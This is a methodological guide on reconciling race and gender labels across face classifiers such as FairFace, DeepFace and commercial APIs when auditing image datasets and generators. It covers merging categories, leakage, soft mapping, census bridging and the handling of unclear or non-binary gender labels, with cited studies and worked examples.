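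This test needs many faces per category. With 100, the margin of error on the percentage of agreement can reach 10 points either way, and halving it takes 400. A random sample of the audited images will include too few faces from rare groups, so more will need to be added. It also helps to include people at the edges of each category, such as Ethiopians and Filipinos, because almost any two classifiers would agree on a sample of only Gambians and Koreans.

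## Build a common scheme for race

Once an auditor knows which categories share people, they can build a common scheme, a single set of groups that every classifier's labels can be translated into. The ideal scheme keeps as much detail as possible without ever putting the same person in different groups depending on which classifier labeled them. A simple procedure finds that scheme for any set of classifiers. The scheme's groups are sometimes too broad to be useful, and the auditor then has to accept less accuracy, leave out some people or lose some detail.

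### The finest common grouping

The auditor first lists every category in every scheme. The auditor then links two categories from different schemes if one person could get the first label from one classifier and the second from another. Categories that are linked, directly or through other categories, form one group.

The result is the finest common grouping, which is the most detailed scheme that keeps every original category wholly inside one group. Splitting a connected set further would cut at least one link, and the people represented by that link would change groups whenever the auditor changed classifiers. Merging groups would lose detail without preventing any such changes, because no link runs between two groups.

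The links between categories should come from the category definitions and from how annotators applied them. If every classifier mistake also counted as a link, nearly every category would connect to every other.

The procedure works well for FairFace and DeepFace. White, Black, Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern each link only to the category with the same name. DeepFace's Asian category links to both East Asian and Southeast Asian in FairFace, so those three form one group. The seven FairFace labels become six groups, and the only detail lost is the split between the two Asian labels.

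Two classifiers can produce different counts even under a correct common scheme. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) applied this six-group scheme to 79,902 faces in a sample from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. FairFace and DeepFace both labeled 50 to 60 percent of the faces White, the largest group, but FairFace labeled more people Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did. The categories match by definition, and DeepFace's race model was very likely trained on FairFace's images, so the difference probably comes from how the two networks handle web photographs.

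### How one category can collapse the scheme

UTKFace has a category called Others, which according to AICIP includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. Adding UTKFace therefore merges those two categories, reducing the six groups to five. If the annotator also labeled some Middle Eastern faces White, as Kärkkäinen and Joo's comparison of datasets suggests, then White joins the merged group too. That leaves Black, Asian, Indian, and one large group for everyone else.

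DiveFace requires more merging. It puts faces from Sub-Saharan Africa and India in one category, so the common scheme has to merge Black and Indian. DiveFace also has so few categories that its Caucasian group probably includes most Latino and Middle Eastern faces, so White would have to merge with the Others group.

| Schemes compared | Groups | Finest common grouping |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, DeepFace | 6 | White; Black; Indian; Latino; Middle Eastern; Asian |
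| The same, with UTKFace | 5 | White; Black; Indian; Asian; Latino with Middle Eastern and Others |
| The same, with DiveFace | 3 | Black with Indian; Asian; White with Latino, Middle Eastern and Others |

Even three groups is probably too many. DiveFace groups Bhutan with India and Africa, but FairFace's annotators labeled faces by appearance and may well have called many Bhutanese faces East Asian. That would merge the Asian group with the one that contains Black and Indian. A Dominican with mostly African ancestry could be labeled Latino in FairFace and placed in DiveFace's African and Indian category, which would merge the two remaining groups. The finest common grouping would then put everyone in one group, because of two countries that together have well under 1 percent of the world's population.

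Auditors therefore tolerate some leakage, the share of faces that two classifiers place in different groups of the common scheme. One way is to link two categories only when they overlap enough. The made-up counts for classifiers A and B, which labeled the same 200 faces, show the trade-off. In each row below, two categories are linked if at least the stated share of the faces in either one also falls in the other.

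| Minimum overlap for a link | Groups | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Any face at all | One group with everyone | 0% |
| 10 percent | Asian; Black with White and Indian | 5% |
| 15 percent | Asian; Black; White with Indian | 10% |
| 30 percent | Asian; Black; White; Indian | 20% |

In the 10 percent row, Black and White fall into the same category, although the classifiers disagreed between those two labels on only one face in 200. This happens because each label overlaps enough with Indian to be linked to it, and the two links form a chain that joins Black to White. An auditor should look for such chains before accepting a merger, and can remove the weakest link by hand if they report doing so.

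The total can also hide a serious leak from a small group. If 2 percent of all faces leak and all of them belong to a group that makes up 4 percent of the collection, half of that group is in the wrong category. It's better to report leakage for each category.

It also helps to repeat the procedure, leaving out a different scheme each time. Here, removing DiveFace brings back five groups, and an auditor may reasonably decide to exclude that dataset so that Black and Indian people remain separate groups.

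### Merge, drop or collect the rest

Merging categories keeps every face in the count, but the audit can no longer detect differences inside the merged group. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their FairFace classifier on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and a collection of protest images. On average, it correctly labeled 88 percent of Asian faces when East and Southeast Asian counted as one category. When they were separate categories, it correctly labeled 76 percent of East Asian faces and 38 percent of Southeast Asian faces. An auditor who reports only "Asian" gets a fairly dependable number, but readers couldn't tell from it if there were no Southeast Asian faces at all.

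Dropping a category removes its faces from the data. This avoids mixing them into the remaining categories, but it changes those categories' shares. In the earlier made-up example, a classifier labeled 100 portraits as 50 White, 20 Latino, 10 Middle Eastern and 20 Black. Without the Latino and Middle Eastern faces, 70 portraits remain and the White share rises from 50 to 71 percent. To compare that share with a reference distribution, an auditor has to drop the same people from the reference, which is often impossible.

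Two auditors who both report having "removed the Latino category" may have done different things. One may have dropped every face that the classifier labeled Latino. The other may have deleted Latino from the classifier's list and given each of those faces the label with the next highest score, which keeps the faces in the data.

Kärkkäinen and Joo write that they merged the finer groups among their seven race labels when they compared FairFace with older datasets. In a note to one set of results, they say they used only White, Black, Asian and Indian, to match UTKFace. They don't state what happened to the Latino and Middle Eastern faces, but the word "only" suggests that they left them out.

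That choice still affects how people read FairFace's accuracy. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite 93.7 percent for White and 75.4 percent for non-White faces as evidence that FairFace outperforms DeepFace, which scored 68 percent. But the 75.4 percent comes from results with four categories, while DeepFace's 68 percent comes from results with six. FairFace may well be the better classifier, but these figures aren't enough to show that.

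A third option is to collect every category that doesn't match into Other. This keeps every face in the data and the well-matched categories separate. But Other contains whoever the rest of the list leaves out, so it will have very different people in it under a three-label scheme than under a six-label scheme. An auditor should not link two Other categories just because their names match.

The most extreme merge reduces race to White and non-White. Radford and colleagues did this in the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. One of their accuracy tables groups the other six FairFace labels as non-White. Nearly any scheme can supply these two groups, and their larger samples help when an audit has few faces. But schemes disagree most about whether to count Latino and Middle Eastern people as White, and Khan and Fu found the lowest average agreement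 on White faces. The merge therefore keeps the least reliable distinction and discards more reliable ones, such as the one between Black and Asian. It suits questions that compare White people with everyone else, provided that the auditor specifies how Latino and Middle Eastern faces were grouped.

### A merger with two studies behind it

Auditors often merge categories without giving a reason, but Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) gave reasons and tested them in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. They used eight image generators to make 56,000 portraits, some from neutral prompts and others from prompts for a happy, angry or otherwise emotional person, and labeled the faces with FairFace.

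They first planned to use the categories White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. On the Chicago Face Database, a set of real studio portraits, FairFace was much less accurate for the Indian and Latino categories than for the others. They therefore combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern into one group called Others, and FairFace was about 90 percent accurate with the resulting four groups.

Then they checked whether people could do better. Nineteen volunteers each looked at 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races, and chose a race from their first impression. The correct answer was the race specified in the prompt. The volunteers correctly labeled 97 percent of Black faces, 96 percent of Asian faces and 89 percent of White faces. They labeled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and chose Latino and Middle Eastern almost equally often for Latino faces.

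The second study used FairFace's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the network converts each face before choosing a label. Faces that the network treats as similar have similar embeddings. Wei and colleagues found the center of each racial group and compared the distance between two centers with the spread of faces around them:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{d(\mu_i, \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}}$$

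Here $\mu_i$ is the center of group *i*, $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical distance of a face in group *i* from its center. A value well above 1 means that the groups are far apart relative to their spread. The values for White, Black and Asian ranged from 5.96 to 7.02. The values between Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern ranged from only 0.11 to 0.48, so those three groups overlapped heavily.

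The evidence isn't strong enough to support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the merger reflects a structural limit on judging race from appearance alone, which a better classifier wouldn't remove. The embeddings come from the part of FairFace that assigns race labels, so if FairFace confuses the three groups, its embeddings will almost inevitably overlap. The result therefore shows how FairFace represents these faces and isn't independent evidence about them.

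The volunteers are independent of FairFace, but they judged generated faces. When a volunteer labels a "Latino" portrait as Middle Eastern, the volunteer may be mistaken, or the generator may have produced a face that looks Middle Eastern. Wei and colleagues observe that two of the generators produced Indian faces closely resembling Latino ones. Sessions averaged about 15 minutes, or three seconds per face. Volunteers also recruited one another, so they may have had similar backgrounds.

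Tests on real photographs support only part of the merger. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests on outside images, FairFace correctly labeled 25 percent of Latino faces, 61 percent of Indian faces and 74 percent of Middle Eastern faces. Latino is a very unreliable category by this measure. Middle Eastern is about as reliable as East Asian, so it seems possible to recognize at least some Middle Eastern faces from photographs. But the Twitter photographs came from only four countries, including Iraq, and a more varied set of Middle Eastern faces might be harder to label.

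Merging three categories into Others stops confusion among them from mattering, but it doesn't reduce confusion between Others and White. When Wei and colleagues asked the generators for White people with particular emotions, FairFace labeled only 70 percent of the happy faces, 72 percent of the angry ones and 80 percent of the disgusted ones as White. It rarely confused White with Asian, so it probably labeled most of the remaining faces as Others.

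Wei and colleagues acknowledge their method's main drawback, which is that it can't show whether a generator draws too many or too few people from any one group within Others. For example, the change in the share of Others across the emotions ranged from a fall of 9.9 percentage points for surprise to a rise of 4.7 points for anger. They decline to interpret these changes because any of the three groups could be responsible, or two could be moving in opposite directions.

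The merged group, Others, also contains more than 40 percent of the world's population. For their reference distribution, Wei and colleagues mostly assigned whole countries to races, with India, Latin America and all remaining regions under Others. White and Black make up about 11 and 17 percent of the world's population, and East and Southeast Asia account for a little under 30 percent. The country rule also differs from how FairFace labels people. If Argentina is assigned to Others, a light-skinned Argentine counts as Others in the reference, but FairFace would probably label a portrait of that person White.

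### The same problem solved by dropping

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) uses the groups White, Black, Asian and Indian. It keeps Indian as a separate category and drops Latino and Middle Eastern. The paper uses classifiers to measure whether its method makes the people within one generated image more diverse. If FairFace or DeepFace returns a label outside the four groups, the paper counts that classifier as abstaining.

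The classifiers were checked on pictures from two image generators. Each prompt described a group of two to four people and named everyone's race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". A picture was kept only if a face detector found exactly the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces with a known intended race. FairFace and DeepFace were compared with CLIP, which was given only the four labels.

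| Classifier | Race accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% |

Agreement among the three was 0.94 by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa but can also handle missing answers.

These figures suggest that Indian faces don't have to go into Others. The prompts covered the four races equally, so about a quarter of the faces should be Indian. Even if all of FairFace's errors and abstentions fell on Indian faces, it would still have labeled nearly three quarters of them correctly. But Indian faces were easier to identify in this test because it included no intentionally Latino or Middle Eastern faces, which are the ones that Wei and colleagues' volunteers confused with Indian.

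The three classifiers would probably agree less on ordinary photographs. A generator asked for "a Black woman" tends to draw someone most viewers would recognize as Black. Ordinary photographs include people who could fit more than one category, people with ancestry from several regions, and faces in shadow or profile. Discarding images with the wrong number of detected faces also removes some of the harder pictures.

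Evidence from web images supports the same conclusion. In the LAION-5B sample, FairFace and DeepFace gave different counts of Asian and Middle Eastern faces. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests, which included all seven categories, FairFace's overall race accuracy was 87 percent on news photographs but 73 percent on Twitter pictures. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön describe FairFace, DeepFace and CLIP as separately built, but FairFace and DeepFace very likely share training images, so CLIP is the more informative comparison.

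The high agreement is still relevant to their own use, because their method pushes each generated person toward a chosen race and its outputs probably resemble the test faces. The agreement is less relevant to the unmodified generators they compare their method with, whose prompts named only occupations. FairFace may label some of those generators' faces Latino or Middle Eastern. The scheme has no category for these labels and treats them as abstentions, but they could be correct. The validation set was built so that every such label was a mistake. An auditor who adopts this approach should publish the number of faces dropped for each generator, because a method could appear to improve the balance of races partly by changing that number.

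### Relabel every image with one model

If the auditor still has the images, they can avoid translating labels by having one vision-language model relabel them all. The validation test uses CLIP for a simple version of this. The auditor writes a caption for each category, and CLIP selects the one that best fits the face. Newer models can also follow written instructions, so the prompt can define each category, which the FairFace paper did not do, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

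Using one list for every image removes the mismatch between schemes, but the labels still depend on which categories the list includes. CLIP never abstained in the test because it had no way to. It would have labeled a Latino face White, Black, Asian or Indian without indicating a problem. A model also may not use all of a detailed list. LLaVA-1.5-7B labeled most Southeast Asian faces East Asian, even though Southeast Asian was one of its options.

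Relabeling two image collections can show how they compare according to one model, but not whether two earlier audits agreed, because it replaces the labels those audits used. All the results will also share the new model's errors, so consistency across collections isn't evidence that the labels are right. Relabeling needs the original images, so it doesn't help with an old audit that published only its counts.

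The auditor should use the same model version, prompt and cropping method for every image, then compare the new labels with several people's judgments on a sample of the images being audited. Without that comparison, relabeling replaces several imperfect classifiers with one whose errors are unmeasured.

### Soft mapping

All the mappings so far send each category to a single group. A soft mapping spreads one category over several others in measured proportions. If $p_i$ is the share of faces with label *i* in the original scheme, the estimated share for label *j* in the new scheme is

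$$\hat{q}_j = \sum_i p_i M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = P(\text{new label } j \mid \text{original label } i).$$

Each row of $M$ sums to one. The formula resembles the earlier one for a confusion matrix, but $M$ compares one classifier's labels with another's and doesn't show which is right. The auditor estimates $M$ by running both classifiers on the same calibration faces, which the test for matching categories has already produced.

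Return to the 100 portraits, with 50 labeled White, 20 Latino, 10 Middle Eastern and 20 Black. The auditor wants to know what a classifier with only White, Black and Asian labels would report. In this made-up example, the calibration faces give these proportions:

| Original label | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Latino | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Middle Eastern | 90% | 0% | 10% |
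| Black | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The estimate for White is 50 + (20 × 0.75) + (10 × 0.90) = 74. The estimate for Black is 20 + (20 × 0.10) = 22, and for Asian it is (20 × 0.15) + (10 × 0.10) = 4. These are the counts the three-label classifier gave in the original example. Mapping every Latino and Middle Eastern label to White would have given 80 White, 20 Black and no Asian faces.

The proportions are valid only if the faces within each original category resemble the calibration faces. Suppose the calibration set's Latino faces come mainly from Argentina and Mexico, and the audit covers portraits of Dominican baseball players. The three-label classifier might label most of those players Black, but the soft mapping would still assign only 10 percent of them to Black. A different crop, a new classifier version or a switch from photographs to generated portraits can also make the proportions invalid.

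Running the mapping in reverse is riskier. An auditor with only the three-label results might want to split the 74 White faces into White, Latino and Middle Eastern. In the example, 15 of the 74, or 20 percent, are Latino. But that 20 percent can be badly wrong for another collection, even if the proportions in the table still hold exactly. In a collection with 20 White, 60 Latino and 20 Black faces, the three-label classifier labels 20 + 45 = 65 faces White, and 45 of those, or 69 percent, are Latino. By Bayes' rule, the reverse proportions depend on how common each group is, which is usually what the auditor is trying to measure.

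Using one set of proportions for every prompt can also erase a difference that the auditor hopes to measure. If a generator draws Latino executives with lighter skin than Latino cleaners, the share that a second classifier labels White will differ between the two jobs. The auditor then needs a separate table of proportions for each job, and enough calibration faces to estimate each table. With 200 Latino faces, the 75 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

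Soft mapping also estimates each group's share of a whole collection without assigning individual faces to groups. It can estimate that 15 of 20 Latino faces would be relabeled White, but not which 15. That's enough for many representation audits. Soft mapping is much less suited to performance audits, which require a group label for each test face.

### How US agencies bridged two race questions

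American statisticians used soft mapping long before the first audits of image generators. Federal rules adopted in 1997 let people choose more than one race, but many states' death certificates still allowed only one. To calculate death rates by race, the National Center for Health Statistics needed death and population counts in the same categories.

The center already ran a health survey that asked people who chose several races which one best described them. Its statisticians used the answers to estimate how likely people with each combination were to choose each race, and let the probabilities vary with factors such as age, sex, Hispanic origin and where people lived. They then used the probabilities to convert the 31 possible answers in the 2000 census (five races, alone or in any combination) to the four categories of the older standard, a method statisticians call bridging.

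Federal guidance also described simpler rules. An agency could assign each person to the largest of their chosen groups other than White, or divide each person equally among the races chosen. Equal division assumes that, for example, people who are both Black and White would choose each label equally often, whereas the survey measured how often they chose each. An auditor can easily get the equivalent measurement by running both classifiers on the same faces, so they rarely need to guess the proportions.

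Bridging may soon be necessary again because the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal statistical standards, revised its rules for data on race and ethnicity in March 2024 (OMB, 2024). The U.S. Department of Education's list of the new minimum categories includes Middle Eastern or North African, and it places Hispanic or Latino alongside White, Black and Asian. These categories are nominally closer to FairFace's, but they still don't separate East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian.

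Agencies don't have to use the new standard yet. In September 2025, OMB (2025) moved the final deadline from March 28 to September 28, 2029. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans, but didn't change the final deadline. What the census will ask is less certain. Wang (2026) reported for NPR in September on a proposal to stop asking about race, in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. In November, Meguerditchian (2026) wrote in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* that it was unknown whether or when the new standard would take effect.

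For now, the Census Bureau classifies people who report a Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. An auditor who compares FairFace labels with current census figures should therefore merge Middle Eastern with White for that comparison, even if the rest of the audit keeps them separate. Alternatively, the auditor can estimate the category missing from the census figures. Meguerditchian estimates that 3.1 million people of Middle Eastern or North African origin lived in the US in 2024 based on reported ancestry alone, or 5.2 million based also on birthplace, language, family relationships and race. These are roughly 0.9 and 1.5 percent of US residents, and the auditor can run the comparison with both figures. However, FairFace may label many of these people White, because origin doesn't determine appearance.

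The auditor should save each classifier's original labels with the images, because the federal categories could change again before 2030 or disappear from the census. A later mapping can then start from the original labels. If the file records only "White", nobody can tell which of those faces a classifier had labeled "Middle Eastern".

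## Reconcile gender labels

Gender labels seem easier to match than race labels because most classifiers use the same two, male and female. An auditor comparing FairFace and DeepFace has no gender categories to merge or drop, though the two classifiers can still label different shares of the same images as male.

Gender labels are hard to reconcile when a picture or person fits neither "male" nor "female". Some newer labelers return "unclear" when gender can't be determined, or "mixed" when a picture shows both men and women. Others return a confidence score, and the auditor sets the minimum score for accepting a label. In self-reported data, some people are non-binary, a label that a two-label classifier cannot return.

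The procedure for finding the finest common grouping fails when a classifier can label a face "unclear". Another classifier might label the same face male or female, so "unclear" links to both labels and everyone ends up in one group. "Unclear" describes the picture rather than the person, since a man photographed from behind may be unclear in that photo and plainly male in the next. An auditor should therefore treat unclear labels as missing information. Non-binary people, by contrast, are a real group for which the classifier has no label.

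### Error rates in 2019

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial image-analysis services. Eight of them classified gender, all using only two labels. Five of those eight returned a probability with the label, and it never fell below 0.5, because the more likely of two labels always gets at least half. For a photo of a young woman next to a statue, Clarifai gave 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A spreadsheet that kept only the label would show "female" both for this photo and for a face scored 0.99.

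They then tested four of the classifiers on 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Every photo showed one clear, mostly visible face, so the test was easier than a typical audit. They treated the hashtag people had put on their own photo as the correct answer, so male was correct for #man and #transman, and female for #woman and #transwoman. The table gives the percentage of photos that each service labeled correctly.

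| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |

The services did worst on trans men, and Amazon labeled 134 of the 350 photos female. Two discrepancies in the paper don't change the overall pattern. Its text describes Microsoft as the most accurate service for trans men, but Clarifai is more accurate in its figures. The counts behind Microsoft's perfect score for #woman add up to only 100 photos, which may be a typing error.

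Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few trans people and showed men in a narrower range of styles than women, but they had no access to that data. Some trans men use only the hashtag #man, and they may look different from those who use #transman, so the error rates may not hold for trans men in general.

Scheuerman and colleagues set accuracy at zero for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary because no service had a label that could be right. Average accuracy is 98 percent for #man and #woman, 88 percent after adding the two trans hashtags, and 51 percent after adding the other three as zeros. A combined figure depends mostly on how many non-binary people the test includes, so an auditor should report each group separately.

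For non-binary people, it's more informative to report which labels the classifier gave them. Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft labeled one #agender person male, while Amazon labeled the same person female. If an auditor adds such labels to the male and female totals, the total each person is counted in depends on the classifier.

Errors on trans people barely affect a count of men and women in a large collection. If trans men make up 1 percent of the people shown, labeling 30 percent of them female lowers the male share by 0.3 percentage points. But these classifiers can't identify who is trans, so an audit of how well a system works for trans people needs self-reported data.

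### What the services return now

Two of the largest providers have since withdrawn their gender labels. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API to avoid bias* reports that Google replaced "man" and "woman" with neutral labels such as "person" in 2020. Microsoft stopped offering gender detection to new customers in June 2022 and let existing customers use it until June 2023. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists gender as retired and warns that misuse of such labels can lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Auditors can therefore no longer rerun audits that relied on Microsoft's gender labels.

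Amazon still offered gender labels in September 2026, when *FaceDetail*, in its technical documentation, listed gender among the available face attributes. According to Amazon's *Gender*, the service predicts male or female from appearance, with a confidence level, and is unsuitable for determining anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the service might label female.

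The same Amazon service labels the gender of celebrities it recognizes as Male, Female, Nonbinary or Unlisted. Hackage's *Amazonka.Rekognition.Types.KnownGender*, a copy of Amazon's documentation for Haskell programmers, lists these labels. They describe a known person's gender identity, so an auditor shouldn't combine them with predictions from faces.

Face++'s *Face Attributes* also lists gender, as does Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes*, which Tencent updated in May 2026. According to its documentation, SkyBiometry, another face-analysis service, labels gender as male or female but returns nothing when it can't determine an attribute. A script that counts only the labels it receives would leave out every unclear face, even if nobody intended that. Comparing the number of faces sent with the number of labels received would reveal the omission.

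Auditors can also create an unclear category themselves by discarding labels below a chosen confidence score. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, argued that an audit of gender classifiers overstated their errors by ignoring confidence, and cited Amazon's advice to use a 99 percent threshold. That objection is fair if the product's users apply the threshold, but if they accept every label, the audit should include the low-confidence mistakes.

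A threshold also leaves confident mistakes in place. In the Instagram test, Clarifai mislabeled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket at 0.951 confidence, so a 90 percent threshold would have kept the error. Scores from different services may not be on the same scale, so an auditor should set each service's threshold using a hand-labeled sample of the images.

General image taggers need a different rule because they return a list of words instead of one gender label. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) ran six taggers on the portraits in the Chicago Face Database. For one White woman, Amazon returned "female" and "woman", Clarifai returned "woman", and Imagga returned "man", "male" and "beard". Microsoft returned both "man" and "woman", while Google and IBM returned no gendered word.

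Microsoft's answer shouldn't count as mixed, because the portrait shows one person and the tags contradict each other. A missing gender word is also ambiguous, since the tagger may have been unsure or may have described something else. To compare the six vocabularies, three researchers independently grouped the tags by theme, then discussed them until they agreed. An auditor can sort a vision-language model's free-text answers the same way.

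### Training a classifier to answer "unclear"

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They first used a detector to draw a box around each person, then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human labels at that size. About 200 million boxes remained.

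Many web images show someone half hidden or standing close to other people, so the classifier used four labels. "Male" and "female" meant that the box showed only people of that perceived gender, and "mixed" meant that it showed both. "Unclear" applied to boxes with no visible person or no clear sign of gender.

To build a training set, Girrbach and colleagues first labeled boxes with one vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, and sampled a million boxes for each of the labels male, female and unclear. They then had InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B each label all 3 million boxes. The prompt told the models to name a gender only if they were sure, and its answer options were shuffled because models can favor a particular letter.

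| Label | Boxes on which all three models agreed |
|---|---|
| Male | 703,756 |
| Female | 739,915 |
| Unclear | 735,713 |
| Mixed | 18,997 |

The total is 2,198,381 boxes, or 73 percent, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.735. The first pass had already balanced the sample, so 73 percent isn't an estimate for all of LAION-400M. The mixed count is doubtful because LLaVA almost never output "mixed" and the paper gives the same count for a different trio of models, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B replaced LLaVA. Without the mixed boxes, the share is still 73 percent.

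The models disagreed most about the label "mixed", but it was rare. Much of the remaining disagreement was about when to answer "unclear". Both models in a pair chose "unclear" for only 65 to 67 percent of the boxes that at least one of them labeled that way. Girrbach and colleagues explain that there is no clear standard for what counts as a visual sign of gender. Two labelers' "unclear" categories therefore need the same test as two "Indian" categories, even though the names match.

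They chose 25,000 examples for each label. For male, female and unclear, they sampled at random from the boxes on which all three models agreed. For mixed, they took the 18,997 boxes on which all three models in the trio that included Qwen agreed, and added 6,003 on which two of those three agreed. They used 80 percent of the examples to train a classifier based on SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

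The classifier labeled 97.2 percent of the test boxes correctly, but these boxes came from the same selection, which left out nearly all the pictures on which the models had disagreed. On two outside datasets, with only male and female as labels, it scored 95 and 90 percent. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score to mistakes in that dataset's labels.

Two people also labeled 648 of the images. The classifier never chose male where they chose female, or the reverse. Its disagreements with them involved the other two labels. For instance, it inferred a gender from the clothing of someone mostly hidden, whom the people labeled "unclear".

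The dataset also labels whole images, but there "mixed" means that the image has at least one person labeled male and one labeled female, perhaps in separate boxes. An image with one man and one person whose gender is unclear gets the label male. Counting images therefore misses some people of unclear gender whom counting boxes would include.

### Three ways to count unclear cases

Suppose classifier A labels 60 of 100 people male and 40 female. Classifier B labels 45 of the same people male, 30 female and 25 unclear. B's male share depends on how the auditor handles the 25 unclear labels.

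| Treatment of the unclear cases | Calculation | Male share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 45 / 75 | 60% |
| Keep them in the total | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Count them all as female | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Count them all as male | 70 / 100 | 70% |

The last two rows are bounds on the true male share, which must lie between 45 and 70 percent if B's male and female labels are correct and everyone is a man or a woman. Keeping unclear cases in the total also gives 45 percent, but that is only the share of people B labeled male. It isn't comparable to A's 60 percent, because A had to label everyone male or female.

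Both classifiers could be wrong even though dropping the unclear cases makes B agree with A exactly, at 60 percent male. Suppose the group has 50 men and 50 women, and B labels 5 of the men and 20 of the women unclear, perhaps because more of the women wear helmets. B's counts are then 45 male, 30 female and 25 unclear. If A labels the 5 unclear men and half of the 20 unclear women male, its counts are 60 male and 40 female.

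In general, if $m$ is the true male share and $u_m$ and $u_f$ are the shares of men and women that B labels unclear, dropping the unclear cases gives

$$\hat{m} = \frac{m(1-u_m)}{m(1-u_m) + (1-m)(1-u_f)}.$$

In a group that includes both men and women, this equals $m$ only when $u_m = u_f$. In the example, $u_m$ is 0.1 and $u_f$ is 0.4, so a true share of 50 percent becomes 60 percent.

Dropping unclear labels can also distort comparisons between groups. For example, a generator might draw 100 teachers and 100 surgeons, with most of the surgeons in masks. The classifier labels the teachers 48 male, 48 female and 4 unclear, and the surgeons 24 male, 16 female and 60 unclear. Without the unclear images, the male shares are 50 percent for teachers and 60 percent for surgeons. But if the unclear images could be anything from all female to all male, the shares range from 48 to 52 percent for teachers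 and from 24 to 84 percent for surgeons, so we can't tell from the labels which group has more men.

The LAION-400M results are similarly uncertain. About 42 percent of boxes were male and 35 percent female, leaving 23 percent unclear or mixed. Dropping those boxes makes the male share 55 percent, while counting them all as female or all as male gives bounds of 42 and 65 percent. The real uncertainty is smaller, because some unclear boxes contain no person and every mixed box contains both men and women. Men probably outnumber women in the collection, but the gender counts alone don't prove it. Because labeling a mixed box as one gender is always wrong, each person in it needs a tighter crop.

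The baseline has to leave out the same cases, as it does when a race category is dropped. Girrbach and colleagues dropped unclear and mixed cases when they studied images whose captions contained words such as "thief" or "suspect", and found men 57 percent more often than in their baseline. For race, more than half of all boxes were unclear, so including them in the baseline would have made most groups' shares appear to at least double. The changes they report for race are mostly much smaller, which suggests that they dropped the same cases from the baseline. The 57 percent figure could still be off if, for example, news sites blur the faces of male suspects more often than female ones.

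An auditor can't safely guess which group the unclear label affects most. In tests, Girrbach and colleagues' separate race classifier mislabeled White people as unclear more often than people of other races. Across all of LAION-400M, however, its scores for Black and unclear tended to rise together, which could mean that it labels more Black people unclear. Requiring higher confidence for race labels also increased the White share, so the discarded labels weren't a random sample.

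The auditor can have several people label the unclear cases, or a random sample if there are too many. If they label 8 of the 25 people in the first example male and 12 female and can't agree on 5, the bounds narrow from 45–70 percent to 53–58 percent. The auditor should publish the number of unclear cases in every group being compared, alongside any share that excludes them.

### The dispute over perceived gender

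Some researchers think that software shouldn't label gender from appearance at all. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that Scheuerman and colleagues would like companies to use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead. One trans woman in their Instagram sample wrote that someone in a store called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready. Three of the services also labeled her male. Google dropped its gender labels, saying that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance.

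Audits use gender labels to describe groups, not to decide how to address a person or whether to admit them. Amazon recommends its predictions mainly for group statistics, such as the share of women on a social media platform, and advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. Girrbach and colleagues likewise publish group statistics and release the individual gender labels only on request. They needed some measure of perceived gender, not just a count of traits such as long hair, to show that the collection's captions link men with crime more often than they do women.

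Two labels still leave non-binary people out, and Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their choice contributes to this erasure. They defend it by arguing that appearance doesn't reveal a non-binary identity, and note that annotators of another dataset, FACET, chose "nonbinary" for less than 1 percent of people. That figure measures how often annotators perceived someone as non-binary, not how many non-binary people were in the pictures.

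Part of the dispute over gender labels doesn't apply to generated portraits, because the people shown aren't real and can't be misgendered or insulted. Viewers will still see most of the faces as men or women, so an auditor can reasonably ask whether a generator draws nearly every engineer as a man.

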